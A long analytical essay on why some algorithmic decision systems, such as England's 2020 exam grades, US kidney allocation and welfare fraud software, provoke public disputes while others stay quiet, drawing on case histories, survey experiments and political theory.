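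Ofqual released a short film and a factsheet about the model in advance, but told schools in its *Letter to heads of centre* (2020) that it would publish the precise details only on results day. The Royal Statistical Society had offered to advise on the design, but Ofqual wanted the society's experts to sign a five-year confidentiality agreement, according to Trendall.

The full method came out on 13 August, the day pupils received their A-level results. Its publication gave pupils more to object to, because a strong pupil at a school with weak past results could now see that earlier pupils' grades had limited their own.

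Students marched against the algorithm, and lawyers prepared to challenge it. On 17 August Ofqual and the government gave way. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) records that students received the higher of the teacher's grade and the algorithm's. Ofqual's chairman later said the fundamental mistake had been to believe that the public would ever accept the plan.

Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland used different models, which all failed too. Northern Ireland had arranged for a person to review any result that differed from the teacher's by at least two grades. The Office for Statistics Regulation's later review, *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, found that individual results had received little checking before pupils saw them. The exam bodies had relied on appeals to fix mistakes, but universities were already deciding whom to admit.

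The exam bodies had found that, on average, the models did not widen the gaps between richer and poorer pupils. That finding could not reassure a pupil who had just lost a place, and many people still believed that poorer pupils had lost out. The Office for Statistics Regulation considers this belief a key cause of the anger.

### How the kidney ranking works

About 100,000 people in the United States are waiting for an organ, most of them for a kidney, according to ABC News' *How the US organ transplant system works and what to ask* (2026). When a kidney becomes available, a national computer system lists compatible patients in order of priority. A local non-profit, called an organ procurement organisation, is supposed to offer the kidney to each patient's doctors in turn until someone accepts.

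Under rules that took effect in December 2014, patients got one point for each year they waited for a kidney and four if they had donated an organ. People whose immune systems would reject most kidneys got extra points because they rarely find a match. Someone who would reject kidneys from 98 per cent of donors got about 24 points, equivalent to 24 years of waiting.

The rules also used an estimate of how long each patient would live after a transplant, based on age, diabetes, previous transplants and time on dialysis. The 20% of patients expected to live longest had priority for the 20% of kidneys expected to last longest. A 30-year-old could therefore be offered one of these kidneys before a 65-year-old who had waited longer.

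### A decade of argument over the rules

Americans had earlier objected to people making such choices without clear rules. In the early 1960s a Seattle doctor with only four dialysis machines and far more patients than he could treat helped set up a committee of local people, including a minister, a housewife and a banker, to decide who would get treatment. The committee had no clear rules, and reports suggested that it favoured men who supported families. *RSF Author David G. Robinson Discusses His New Book*, a Russell Sage Foundation interview with a scholar who has studied the kidney system, describes the public backlash. Robinson calls a numerical score a "moral anesthetic", because it is easier to say that a patient had a higher score than to say that their life was worth more.

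The transplant network began redesigning the kidney rules in about 2004. Its first idea was to give each kidney to whoever would gain the most years of life. A young patient who would gain 15 years would always get the kidney over an old patient who would gain five. At public meetings, people objected that this would almost shut older patients out. It would also penalise people whose health had suffered from a lack of good medical care. Robinson notes that kidney failure is three or four times as common among Black Americans as among white Americans.

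In 2011 the network considered another plan, which would have offered most kidneys first to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. It dropped the plan after federal officials warned that it might violate age discrimination law. In the final rules, the network compromised by matching on expected survival only for the best fifth of kidneys.

Robinson admires the process, although nobody got exactly what they wanted. Planners explained the options in plain language and published forecasts of how each one would affect different groups, and a separate organisation audits the results. But a fair ranking doesn't help people who never get onto the list. The government judges hospitals on how many of their transplant patients survive, which gives hospitals a reason to turn away risky patients. Hospitals also differ in which kidneys they will accept, and one large study found a 16-fold difference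 in how quickly they gave patients a transplant.

### When officials skipped the list

Public anger was greatest in 2025, when people learned that officials often ignored the ranking. Marcus Edsall-Parr, a 15-year-old, was first in line for a kidney that was an unusually good match, but the procurement organisation let a hospital choose its own recipient, and the kidney went to a man 3,557 places lower. Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Organ transplant system ‘in chaos’ as waiting lists are ignored* (2025), a reprint of a *New York Times* investigation, describes his case and reports that over five years more than 1,200 people died after getting near the top of a list and being skipped, though their doctors might have turned the organ down.

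Officials departed from the order of the transplant waiting list for about 1 per cent of organs in 2019 and 18 per cent in 2024 (Wilkerson 2025, *AOOS Workgroup Update*). They said they did this to avoid wasting organs that doctors had repeatedly refused. But between 2020 and 2023, as the number of kidneys given out of order rose from 342 to 2,927 a year, the share of kidneys that went unused also rose (Hooper Lundy & Bookman, *Health Equity*). White patients received 46 per cent of organs when officials followed the list and 50 per cent when they did not.

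Patients rarely know their place on the list, and even their hospital may not learn that someone skipped them, a researcher told HCPLive (2026). The government launched a public dashboard of such cases in August 2025, and by April 2026 early data showed they had become less common (OPTN, 2026). In this dispute, people wanted officials to follow the algorithm. The ranking also strengthened Marcus's case because it showed he had been first.

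Another fault stayed hidden for much longer. Laboratories estimated kidney function from a blood test and raised the result if the patient was Black. Patients not yet on dialysis could start accruing waiting time for a transplant only when their estimate fell to 20 or below. A common formula added about 16 per cent, so a result of 18 became 20.9 and the patient did not qualify. The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025) reports that this delayed transplants for years. Patients could not feel the difference between 18 and 20.9, and few would have known that the formula put them at a disadvantage.

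The network has since banned the adjustment and made hospitals restore the lost waiting time. ConsultantLive's *OPTN policy gave back time to waitlisted Black kidney candidates* reports on a September 2026 study, which found that more Black patients then received transplants and that this did not reduce the number for other groups.

### Thirteen systems compared

The ratings below are rough, and someone else could reasonably change several of them. Each row describes a typical case, so the spam filter row reflects a recipient's experience rather than a political campaign's. "Quiet" means that any public conflict has been small for the system's size.

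| System | Reception | Legibility | Contestability | Value-ladenness | Named decision subject | Size of one error | Speed of reversal | Who pays for error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive signals | Quiet | Low | Low | High | No | Seconds | Minutes | Road users |
| Web load balancing | Quiet | Low | Low | Low | No | Under a second | Seconds | Mostly the website |
| Card fraud screening | Quiet | Block visible, rule secret | High | Low | Yes | A delayed purchase | Minutes | Mostly bank or shop |
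| Spam filters | Quiet | Folder visible, rule secret | High | Low | Yes | A missed message | Seconds, if noticed | Recipient and sender |
| Credit scores | Quiet since the 1970s | Refusal visible, formula secret | Medium | Medium | Yes | A refused or dearer loan | Weeks or more | Mostly the borrower |
| Hiring software | Quiet, with some lawsuits | Low | Low | Medium | Yes | A lost job | Rarely possible | Applicant |
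| Kidney ranking | Quiet until 2025 | Rule public, skipped offers hidden | Low | High | Yes | Possibly a life | Rarely possible | Patient |
| Red-light cameras | Disputed | High | Medium | Medium | Yes | About $100 | Weeks | Car owner |
| Boston school hours | Disputed | High | Low | High | Each school's families | A disrupted daily routine | 15 days, for everyone | Families |
| Welfare fraud systems | Disputed | Debt visible, rule often hidden | Low in practice | Medium | Yes | Often thousands of dollars | Months or years | Claimant |
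| Court risk scores | Disputed | Score visible, formula sometimes secret | Low | High | Yes | Time in jail | Too late for time served | Defendant |
| Content moderation | Disputed | Removal visible, rule partly public | Medium | High | Yes | A post or account | Hours to weeks | User |
| England's 2020 grades | Disputed | High | Low | High | Yes | A university place | Four days, for everyone | Pupil |

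### Each feature alone

Whether people can see what they have lost matters more than whether the system is legible, which does not separate the two groups. Signals are opaque and quiet, but the Dutch welfare system SyRI was secret and a court struck down the law behind it. Ofqual published its formula, and the points behind the PSA bail score are public, but both met strong opposition. In every disputed system in the table, people can usually see their losses. Kidney patients could read the rules but could not tell when they had been passed over for a kidney. Visible losses such as blocked card payments and refused loans do not always cause disputes, though.

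Whether people can appeal a decision doesn't separate the two groups either. Platforms face constant disputes even though they offer appeals, and drivers rarely ask for a way to appeal a red light, though none exists. Northern Ireland abandoned its exam grades despite having automatic reviews.

Whether a task involves value judgments does not separate the quiet systems from the disputed ones, because signals and the kidney ranking both involve choices between people's interests. Some disputes also arise without disagreement about values. Australia's Robodebt scheme demanded money that people did not owe, which almost everyone agrees a government should not do.

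All the disputed systems affect people who can show that a decision was about them or their family. But card screening, spam filters and credit scores do too, so being able to show this may be necessary for most disputes without being enough to cause one.

The harm a single error can do is also a poor predictor of which systems people dispute. Americans have fought over traffic cameras for much longer than over kidney allocation, although a camera fine is about $100 and a wrong kidney decision can kill a patient.

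Who bears the harm from errors only partly explains which systems are quiet. Load balancing and card screening are both quiet, and their operators bear much of the harm. But with the other five quiet systems, most of the harm falls on the people they affect.

Speed of reversal separates the quiet systems from the disputed ones better than any other feature. The four systems whose mistakes usually end or can be corrected within a day are all quiet. The six disputed systems are all slower, if moderation counts as slow because many appeals take more than a day. Ofqual reversed all its grades in four days, but until then a pupil had no quick way to get a grade corrected. The exceptions are credit scores, hiring software and the kidney ranking, which are slow but quiet. Speed alone therefore sorts ten of the 13 systems correctly.

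### Combinations of features

The disputed systems are plausibly those that cause a serious, visible loss to an identifiable person who cannot quickly undo it. Such a loss is easy to recognise as an injury, and the person has a reason to seek out a court or a reporter for as long as it lasts.

This explanation accounts for the kidney ranking and hiring software, which cause serious losses that few people can trace to a decision. But it also gets only ten of the 13 systems right. It wrongly predicts disputes over credit scores and no disputes over cameras and content moderation, where a single fine or deleted post is usually a small loss.

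Dropping the word "serious" would raise the score to 12 and leave only credit scores unexplained. But that would be changing the rule to fit results already seen. It would also predict disputes over every small, slow mistake that people can see, which seems unlikely.

People may instead object to moderation even when it hasn't affected their own posts. Many critics of Meta have not had a post removed, but they object to a rule about what everyone may say, and they can see its results on their screens. The value judgments in a task may therefore matter mainly when people can see a disputed rule at work, which would explain why traffic signal timing causes so little argument.

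Changes within a single system are better evidence than these scores, because fewer other factors vary. The kidney ranking existed long before 2025, but the dispute grew when reporters showed named patients what they had lost. Officials had also begun to skip far more people, so visibility was not the only change. Banks block payments with little protest, but the same banks have faced political campaigns over closed accounts, which customers cannot restore with a text message as they can a blocked payment. Boston's families fought a list of new school hours but accepted new bus routes from the same team.

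### Why 13 systems cannot settle the question

Many explanations could fit 13 hand-picked systems described by seven features. If each feature is either present or absent, a rule for predicting disputes can require it, exclude it or ignore it, which makes 3⁷ = 2,187 possible rules. Even if coin tosses had decided which systems people disputed, an average of about four rules would predict at least 12 of the 13 outcomes correctly, and about 100 would predict at least ten.

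The systems are also in the table partly because of how people received them, and knowing that reception makes it hard to rate their features impartially. Other features could separate the quiet systems from the disputed ones equally well. One is whether everyone affected gets the news at once, as Ofqual's pupils and Boston's parents did, which made it easier for them to compare losses and protest together. Another is whether the system accuses people of wrongdoing, as cameras and welfare fraud systems do.

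Some disputes evidently begin because people expect a loss, before anyone has suffered one. The Data Justice Lab's collection, for example, includes pre-emptive bans on facial recognition.

A system that had caused serious, visible and lasting losses to named people for decades without a public fight would be the clearest evidence against the combined explanation. The National Resident Matching Program, which has used a formula to assign new American doctors to hospitals since the 1950s, comes close. Each March, thousands of applicants learn that they have no place. But some doctors sued in 2002, claiming that the system held down their pay, so it is not a perfect counterexample.

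Ordinary exam grades may be a stronger counterexample. Statistics also help to set grade boundaries in a normal year, and some pupils lose university places because of an unexpected result. The loss is as serious and visible as it was in 2020, and an appeal can still come too late. Yet the Office for Statistics Regulation considers that the established process commands public confidence. One difference is that pupils in a normal year have sat the exam, so their results depend on something they did. That cannot be the whole explanation either, because kidney patients long accepted their place on the list despite having little control over it.

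## What surveys and experiments show about acceptance

Exam grades, kidney rankings and traffic signals differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference changed people's reactions. Researchers can get round this by describing invented decisions in short vignettes, varying the details and asking people to rate them. The ratings measure perceived legitimacy, fairness or support, but not whether anyone would complain.

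### Potholes, patrols and parole

In *Governing algorithmic decisions*, Waldman and Martin (2022) asked Americans about five kinds of government decision: which potholes to fix, which neighbourhoods the police should patrol, which schools should get state money, which health services a patient should receive, and which prisoners to release early. One group rated decisions made by a computer program, and a separate group rated the same decisions made by people.

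Waldman and Martin built each vignette by combining details at random. Each one included the share of decisions that had turned out to be wrong, from 10 to 50 per cent, and whether the agency had gathered the data for this purpose or taken it from people's online browsing. If a program made the decision, a final sentence stated whether the organisation told citizens about the program, hired someone to oversee the decision, or did neither.

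Each person rated 30 vignettes by moving a slider to show how much they agreed that "This decision is legitimate". The scale ran from −100 to 100, but the slider did not show the numbers. In all, 294 people rated the program's decisions and 305 rated the human ones.

| Detail in the vignette (algorithmic decisions) | Mean legitimacy |
|---|---|
| Potholes | 1.88 |
| Police patrols | −5.47 |
| School funding | −7.78 |
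| Health services | −11.27 |
| Parole | −13.49 |
| 10% of decisions wrong | 17.74 |
| 20% wrong | −0.08 |
| 30% wrong | −9.23 |
| 40% wrong | −19.65 |
| 50% wrong | −25.61 |
| No notice or oversight | −26.39 |
| Notice to citizens | −3.86 |
| Human oversight | 8.94 |

The task changed the mean rating by about 15 points, compared with 35 for oversight and 43 for the error rate. These differences partly depend on which values the researchers chose for each factor. If the error rates had ranged only from 10 to 20 per cent, they would have changed the mean by about 18 points, not much more than the task did.

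Each additional 10 percentage points of error lowered the rating by 10 to 12 points for every task. People penalised filling the wrong pothole about as heavily as keeping the wrong prisoner in jail, although an earlier group of 400 had rated parole as far more critical to someone's life than pothole repair. Respondents spent about 20 seconds on each vignette, so they may have reacted to the percentage without thinking much about what it meant.

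The results do not show a general dislike of algorithms. Averaged over all the vignettes, the program's decisions scored about −7 and the human decisions about −9. People also penalised human decision-makers more for errors. Each additional 10 percentage points in the error rate lowered the score by about 15 points for humans, compared with 11 for the program.

### What "oversight" meant

Human oversight helped most where the stakes were high. Compared with notice alone, it raised the rating by about 19 points for parole, 17 for police patrols and 13 for health services, but by only 2 for potholes. With oversight, Waldman and Martin no longer found statistically significant differences between the tasks, but they report only that the p-values were above 0.03. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if none exists. Researchers usually call a result significant below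 0.05, so some of the differences might have passed the usual test.

In the vignettes, the organisation "hires a privacy professional to oversee the decision", but respondents were not told whether this person read individual cases, could overrule the program or knew anything about parole. The error rates were just as high with an overseer as without one, so respondents gave the organisation credit for a reviewer who had not reduced its mistakes. A real agency might get the same credit for a reviewer who changes nothing. In Michigan, for example, staff who took part in fraud findings applied the same rules as the software.

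Respondents who read about a program without oversight also read an explicit statement that the organisation neither notified citizens nor supervised the decision, which few agencies would announce. Replacing that statement with one about notice raised the mean by 23 points, and replacing the one about notice with one about human oversight added another 13. Part of the 35-point difference may therefore be a reaction to an organisation openly admitting a failing.

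Waldman and Martin found their respondents on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. About four in ten were between 25 and 34, and only 3 per cent were 65 or older. This sample can give useful evidence about which details change people's ratings, which is what the researchers wanted to know, but it cannot show whether Americans as a whole would accept an algorithm that schedules pothole repairs.

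### Mechanical and human tasks

The task mattered much more in an earlier experiment. *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions* (Lee, 2018) divided management decisions into those that seem to need mechanical skills, such as processing numbers, and those that seem to need human skills, such as judging character. In 2016, 228 Americans each read one story in which either a manager or an algorithm made the decision, and rated it from 1 to 7.

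| Decision | Fairness: manager | Fairness: algorithm | Trust: manager | Trust: algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning factory maintenance | 6.21 | 5.90 | 5.33 | 5.52 |
| Scheduling café shifts | 3.96 | 3.61 | 3.66 | 3.29 |
| Choosing job applicants to interview | 5.78 | 4.20 | 5.37 | 3.55 |
| Evaluating call-centre staff | 6.11 | 3.39 | 5.00 | 2.48 |

For the two mechanical tasks, the differences between ratings of the manager and the algorithm were small enough to be due to chance. People rated café scheduling poorly in both cases because the worker got only a few hours' notice. For hiring and staff evaluation, they rated the algorithm much lower than the manager. Lee had expected them to find the algorithm fairer in these tasks because it has no moods or favourites.

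Participants' comments help explain why they did not. They often thought a manager's decision was fair because making it was part of the manager's job. They doubted that an algorithm could recognise a good applicant whose résumé lacked the right keywords, or understand a caller's tone of voice. These doubts were reasonable in 2016, but AI has since become much better at understanding language, so people might answer differently now. Only about 28 people read each version of each story, so the exact averages are uncertain.

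Better technology may not remove all objections to algorithmic decisions. In nine studies published in the journal *Cognition* in 2018, the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found that people did not want machines to make moral decisions in medicine, law, driving and the military. People objected partly because they thought machines could not fully think or feel, and they still objected when the machine's decision turned out well. Limiting the machine to giving advice reduced the aversion but did not remove it.

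This fits the effect of human oversight in Waldman and Martin's study. It also suggests why responses differed less across their tasks than across Lee's. Deciding whom to release on parole is morally serious, but their vignette described it as estimating a risk, which sounds more mechanical than judging a person.

### Accuracy in a German survey

People sometimes pay little attention to accuracy. Wenzelburger, König and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms in the public sector*, surveyed 2,661 people from an online panel representative of Germans aged 18 to 74. Some read about software that predicts burglaries so that police can watch risky areas more closely, and others about software that predicts skin cancer so that doctors can screen patients more intensively.

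The researchers also varied how well the software worked. One group saw versions that caught 5 to 15 per cent of burglaries or cancers, and another saw versions that caught 85 to 95 per cent. Support for the policing software averaged 0.60 in the first group and 0.63 in the second, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the cancer software, the averages were 0.64 and 0.66.

Trust in the organisation and the importance of the problem seemed to matter more. In the model that Wenzelburger and colleagues fitted to the answers, predicted support for the software is almost 0.2 higher for someone who gives security or health the highest possible importance than for someone who gives it the lowest. Predicted support is also 0.11 to 0.17 higher for someone with the highest trust in the institutions involved than for someone with the lowest.

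Few people are at either extreme, however. A typical difference between two people in trust or importance is associated with a difference in support of only about 0.03, roughly the same as the effect of accuracy. Software still had to go from nearly useless to nearly perfect to gain that much support, which is surprising. The survey also randomised only accuracy, so the results for trust and importance are correlations. People who trust the police may support policing software for some other reason, such as their politics.

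Errors probably mattered more to Waldman and Martin's respondents because they saw error rates vary across 30 vignettes and could compare them. Each German respondent saw only good software or only bad software, and Wenzelburger and colleagues suspect that respondents had no standard for judging it. Members of the public also tend to encounter one system at a time, so the German survey is more realistic in this respect. But the researchers add that people may care more about a system's flaws when they see actual failures. For example, people who see a newspaper photograph of a stationary car that was ticketed for speeding can recognize the error without comparing systems.

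People who wanted more openness from government supported the policing software less, but there was no such pattern for the cancer software. The researchers suggest that people see policing as a greater threat to their liberty.

### Giving reasons for a refusal

Fairness ratings also depend on what an agency tells the person it turns down. *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) reports an experiment with 4,250 people, chosen to match the German population by age, gender and education. The participants read about an asylum seeker who wanted to move closer to his sister, a mother who wanted a bilingual daycare place for her daughter, and a student applying for a master's degree.

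Each participant saw letters that either carried an official's signature or stated that the decision was fully automated. The letters came in five versions. In the daycare case, they all told the mother that her child had not got a place, but they differed in what came next:

- One gave no reason.
- One said only that the office had followed the applicable regulations.
- One described the general rule for allocating places.
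- One gave the rule and added that the mother could have received an offer if she had considered centres further away.
- One gave the rule and explained that the centres she had chosen were full.

When the letters gave no reason, people rated the automated decisions about 0.6 points less fair than the human ones on a scale from 1 to 7. Adding a reason, such as why the centres were full, raised the rating by about 0.8 points for human decisions and 1.2 for automated ones, which narrowed the gap to about 0.2 points. An automated refusal with an individual reason scored about 0.6 points higher than a human refusal with none, so in this experiment the reason mattered more than who had decided.

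The size of the gap depended on the case. When decisions came with individual reasons, Henning and Langenbach found no statistically significant gap in the refugee or student cases, but part of the gap remained in the daycare case.

Even the sentence about applicable regulations raised ratings by 0.3 to 0.4 points, although it gave the applicant almost no information. An agency could therefore look fairer without becoming easier to challenge. The researchers also wrote all the reasons themselves, whereas an agency that uses a complex statistical model may not be able to say truthfully which fact led to a refusal.

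### Winning and losing

A later German experiment found no benefit from explaining how an AI system works. In *AI Resource Allocation*, Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025) asked 929 people to test an AI system that supposedly shared out work tasks, working hours, allotment gardens and kindergarten places. Participants entered their preferences and waited while 40 fictional people appeared to do the same. The researchers then decided at random who got what they wanted.

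Before learning the result, participants saw either no explanation, a short summary of the factors the system considered, or a longer account with a description of the algorithm, a diagram of a neural network and a table of other people's preferences. Esch and colleagues expected the short summary to work best, but found strong evidence that none of the explanations made an overall difference to fairness, trust or acceptance.

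Getting the preferred result influenced every rating more than any other factor. People who won even thought the procedure was fairer, although it was the same for those who lost. People also rated the system more highly when they thought of the task as mechanical.

In the two German experiments, Esch and colleagues explained how the system worked before participants knew the result, while Henning and Langenbach's most effective letters explained why a particular person had lost. This does not fully explain the difference in results, because a general rule also raised ratings in Henning and Langenbach's experiment, though by less.

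*Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (Martin and Waldman, 2022), a companion study of decisions by companies, found that notices and impact statements (published assessments of a system's likely effects) generally did not make algorithmic decisions seem more legitimate. Offering an appeal helped when the result was bad. But neither an appeal nor a good result made up for using a factor such as race or the day of the week.

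This is some evidence that being able to contest a decision matters to people who lose. It also suggests that appeals are of limited help when people object to the rule behind a decision, as they often do in content moderation.

### Jobs that people would keep from AI

Better performance should eventually win over people who object to AI because they think it works badly, but not people who object on principle. Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School tried to separate the two groups by asking Americans about 940 occupations. According to their summary, reproduced in Market Design's *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), they matched their sample to the census and collected 23,570 ratings.

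*Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, reports that Friis and Riley's 2,357 participants accepted automation for about 30 per cent of occupations with AI as it stood at the time. The figure rose to 58 per cent when Friis and Riley asked them to imagine AI that was better and cheaper than a person. Between 94 and 96 per cent supported AI as a tool that helps people work.

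Friis and Riley classed about 12 per cent of occupations as off-limits no matter how good AI became, including caregiving, therapy and spiritual leadership. Allwork.Space's *Americans Support AI Taking 30% Of Jobs, According to New Study* (2026) similarly reports strong resistance to AI in work that involves trust, care and human meaning. Its headline is misleading, though, because occupations differ in size. There are far more care workers than clergy, for example, so 30 per cent of occupations need not contain 30 per cent of jobs.

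There are only about 25 ratings per occupation. If half of 25 people accept automating an occupation, the true share could easily be anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent. The overall averages are much more reliable than the result for any one occupation.

Other research suggests that objections on principle are common among people who oppose AI. Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes researchers who surveyed representative samples of Americans. Most opponents of AI said they would not change their minds even if it proved safe and beneficial. People who objected to one use, such as AI art, also tended to object to others, such as legal tools or romantic companions.

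These findings are compatible with Friis and Riley's, because a majority of opponents can still be a small share of the public. If 30 per cent of people opposed AI and 60 per cent of those opponents would never change their minds, these firm opponents would make up 18 per cent of the public. People may also be wrong about what would change their minds.

The researchers quoted by Marginal Revolution interpret their results as evidence of a general moral stance towards AI. Similarly, in the German survey, low support was more closely related to discomfort with technology than to trust or the importance of the problem. These findings are consistent with the experiments on task type, because some people may rate every use of AI lower than others do, while almost everyone is more comfortable with AI in factories than in therapy.

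### Why a low rating may not lead to a protest

Survey ratings poorly predict which systems people dispute. Martin and Waldman cite a 2018 survey in which about two thirds of Americans found algorithmic financial scoring and hiring decisions unacceptable. Yet credit scores have drawn fairly little dispute since the 1970s, and hiring software has led to only a few lawsuits.

Survey vignettes give respondents information that people rarely have in real life. Respondents learn that an algorithm made the decision, how often it was wrong and whether anyone was checking. A rejected job applicant may know none of this. In the terms that Felstiner and colleagues used for disputes, respondents start with most of the "naming" (recognizing a harm) and "blaming" (holding someone responsible for it) already done, and only have to give a rating.

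Moving a slider also takes little effort, while a real complaint can take months and may need a lawyer. Respondents do not have to live with the result either. Esch and colleagues' participants knew that the AI would not affect them, and Lee's judged what happened to a fictional worker. If winning or losing influences ratings even in a simulation, a parent whose child has actually lost a kindergarten place may react much more strongly.

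Average ratings can also hide the people most likely to start a dispute. Suppose two systems each affect 100,000 people. Everyone rates the first at −10, a mild dislike that leads to no complaints. For the second, 98,000 people give a rating of 10 and 2,000 give −100. The second system has the better average, 7.8, but 2,000 people are angry enough that they might sue.

Some evidence links ratings to behaviour. Lee cites research in which people behaved in real life much as they had in scenario experiments, and other work in which employees who felt unfairly treated retaliated against their employers. But employees know who their employer is and can talk to colleagues who have been treated the same way, while people affected by government software often have neither advantage.

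Wenzelburger and colleagues doubt that the public will press governments hard to justify the value judgements built into their algorithms, because people seldom deal with the software directly and rely instead on their trust in the organisation that runs it. They also think politicians can attack or defend an algorithm without discussing how it works. A well-designed system could therefore meet opposition, and a bad one could go unchallenged if a trusted agency runs it.

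### Connecting ratings to complaints

To find out whether low ratings lead to complaints, researchers could work with an agency that sends thousands of decisions. They could choose at random which refusal letters included an individual reason, though they could not ethically give people wrong decisions on purpose. They would then ask some recipients how fair the decision was and count complaints and appeals from all of them.

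Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose one recipient in 1,000 normally makes a formal complaint, and giving individual reasons in the letter cuts that to one in 2,000. Researchers would need about 47,000 letters with individual reasons and 47,000 without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A group the size of Henning and Langenbach's, split evenly between the two kinds of letter, would produce only about three complaints on average, even if all the decisions were real.

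Ratings and complaints might also give conflicting evidence about acceptance. A clear reason can make a refusal seem fairer to most people while showing a few of them exactly what to challenge. A fall in complaints would be ambiguous, because people may have accepted the decision or given up. The researchers would have to interview some of the people who did not complain to find out which.

Public disputes are rarer than individual complaints, so studying them would require many systems as well as many people. Researchers could pick systems from a government register before knowing how the public would receive them. They would record each system's error rate, ask the people affected whether they knew about it and what they thought, and then follow lawsuits, protests and press coverage for several years. If 5 per cent of the 409 systems in Canada's federal register led to a dispute, researchers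 could compare about 20 disputed systems with nearly 390 undisputed ones.

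## Explanations that look to politics rather than to the task

The closure of Nigel Farage's bank account caused a national controversy in Britain, while Muslim charities with a similar complaint had attracted little attention. These closures would look much the same in a study that recorded only the features of each decision. Farage had better evidence, but he also had a large audience and ministers who took his side. Political scientists, sociologists and lawyers have explained such differences less by the task than by who is affected, who runs the system and where people can complain.

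### Costs spread over many people

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups often fail to pursue interests their members share, because each member benefits from a successful campaign whether or not they helped. Suppose a traffic signal plan costs each of 100,000 road users $10 a year in lost time, or $1 million in total. A $50,000 campaign to change the plan would be worth funding. But a driver who gives $50 to the campaign gains only $10 a year, and would gain the same amount by letting others pay. If one company stood to lose the whole $1 million, it would pay for the campaign itself.

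The political scientist James Q. Wilson applied this idea to regulation. He expected that when a policy benefits a few people and slightly burdens many others, the few would get their way quietly unless somebody, such as a campaigner or a reporter, took up the cause of the many.

Several of the cases fit this explanation. Companies planning data centres opposed PJM's rule on power cuts before anyone had lost power. The Republican National Committee sued over Gmail's spam filter, but ordinary users who had missed messages did not. Industry groups defeated the American ban on including medical debt in credit reports, which would have removed an average of about $3,300 from millions of people's records.

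Traffic cameras fit Wilson's account less well. Their fines fall on many drivers, while the benefits are concentrated on the city and its contractor, so the account would predict little resistance. People resisted anyway, perhaps partly because several places let them vote on the cameras, which takes much less effort than organising a campaign.

Welfare claimants are a harder test of political explanations because they are numerous, usually poor and rarely organised. Other people took up their cases. In Michigan, a law professor represented some claimants, and the United Auto Workers union joined an early federal lawsuit. In Australia, legal aid lawyers brought a test case in which the government conceded in 2019 that a debt based on income averaging was unlawful. In the Netherlands, civil rights groups, two writers and a trade union challenged SyRI.

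Wilson's account allows for such helpers, but it could explain any outcome unless it also predicts when they will appear. It does suggest that people who depend on helpers will wait longer. Boston's parents got the new school hours withdrawn in 15 days, while Robodebt ran for nearly four years. However, the difference may also be due to timing, since Boston's families all got the news at once and Robodebt's letters went out over years. The Data Justice Lab's list of cancelled systems cannot settle the question, because a system whose victims had no one to speak for them was unlikely to appear on it.

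### Silence in a steel town

People may also stay silent because someone powerful has kept an issue from coming up. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz made this argument in 1962 against political scientists who studied power only by looking at who won open disagreements. *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) defines "nondecision-making" as limiting decisions to safe issues by manipulating a community's values, myths and procedures. Their example is a small American town where school administrators kept their grievances to themselves. Rural values dominated the town, and it settled every question by unanimous vote, so the administrators expected to lose.

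Matthew Crenson tested the idea in a 1971 book on air pollution, which Lukes (2021) describes in *Power*. Crenson compared two neighbouring cities in Indiana with similar populations and equally dirty air. East Chicago, which had several steel companies, acted against pollution in 1949. Gary, which US Steel had built and dominated, did not act until 1962. US Steel hardly ever took part in the debate. One campaigner recalled that its executives would agree that pollution was terrible and then do nothing, which left the campaigners with no one to fight. Crenson also analysed interviews with political leaders in 51 cities and found that pollution was less likely to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power.

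Part of Crenson's explanation is the same as Wilson's. Clean air benefits everyone a little, while a few companies pay for it. Crenson adds that a company's reputation can discourage people from raising the subject.

The silence about traffic signals could in principle resemble the silence about air pollution in Gary. Lukes explains what evidence would show that silence comes from power and not consent. In Gary, it was safe to assume that people would rather not breathe poison, similar people nearby had acted, and Crenson could describe how the company discouraged complaints. Where people's wishes are less obvious, researchers can look at what people do when control over them weakens or they get a chance to escape it. Lower castes in India, for example, seemed to accept their rank but often took opportunities to rise, and many people at the very bottom converted to religions that preached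 equality. Lukes accepts that such evidence is never conclusive.

By this test, the lack of complaints about web load balancing seems to reflect genuine indifference, because its rules are public. Traffic signals are a less clear case. If people in Perth, where the timing data are public, complain about signals no more than people in Sydney do, secrecy is probably not why most people don't complain. Checking this would require counting complaints in both cities.

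Oregon's engineering board more directly used its power over who may speak when it fined Mats Järlström, who had criticized the yellow-light formula. If fear of the board had kept many other people quiet, more critics should have come forward after he won in court. If few did, that would suggest that most people had nothing they wanted to say.

Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, objected that Bachrach and Baratz had not distinguished covert control from a more general bias in how institutions work. The difference matters for traffic signals because officials in Sydney could reverse their decision to withhold data, but releasing the data would not change the formula. A formula that counts cars but not pedestrians favours drivers even if no official today intends it to.

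Power also does not reliably prevent disputes. Meta and Google are much richer than US Steel was, yet people constantly argue about how they moderate content. US Steel's influence came from Gary's dependence on it for jobs, whereas Meta's critics include governments and political parties that do not depend on it in that way. Job applicants may be closer to Gary's position, since someone who needs work may hesitate to accuse a company whose software screens applications for many employers.

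### How drivers won the junctions

Another explanation is that people stop noticing what they are used to. In a 1996 study of a computer system built for biologists, Susan Leigh Star and Karen Ruhleder listed the typical properties of infrastructure, including that its users take it for granted and that it becomes visible when it breaks down. If habit explains why signals cause few disputes, people should have argued about the signals, or the priorities behind them, when they were new.

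Americans did argue about priorities on city streets. In *Street Rivals*, Norton (2007) shows that in about 1910 most Americans thought the streets were for everyone. Pedestrians crossed where they liked and children played in the road. Traffic accidents probably killed more than 210,000 Americans between 1920 and 1929, and about three quarters of those who died in cities were pedestrians. Judges, juries and newspapers usually blamed drivers. In *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders*, Norton recounts a New York judge saying in 1923 that driving was a privilege the state could withdraw.

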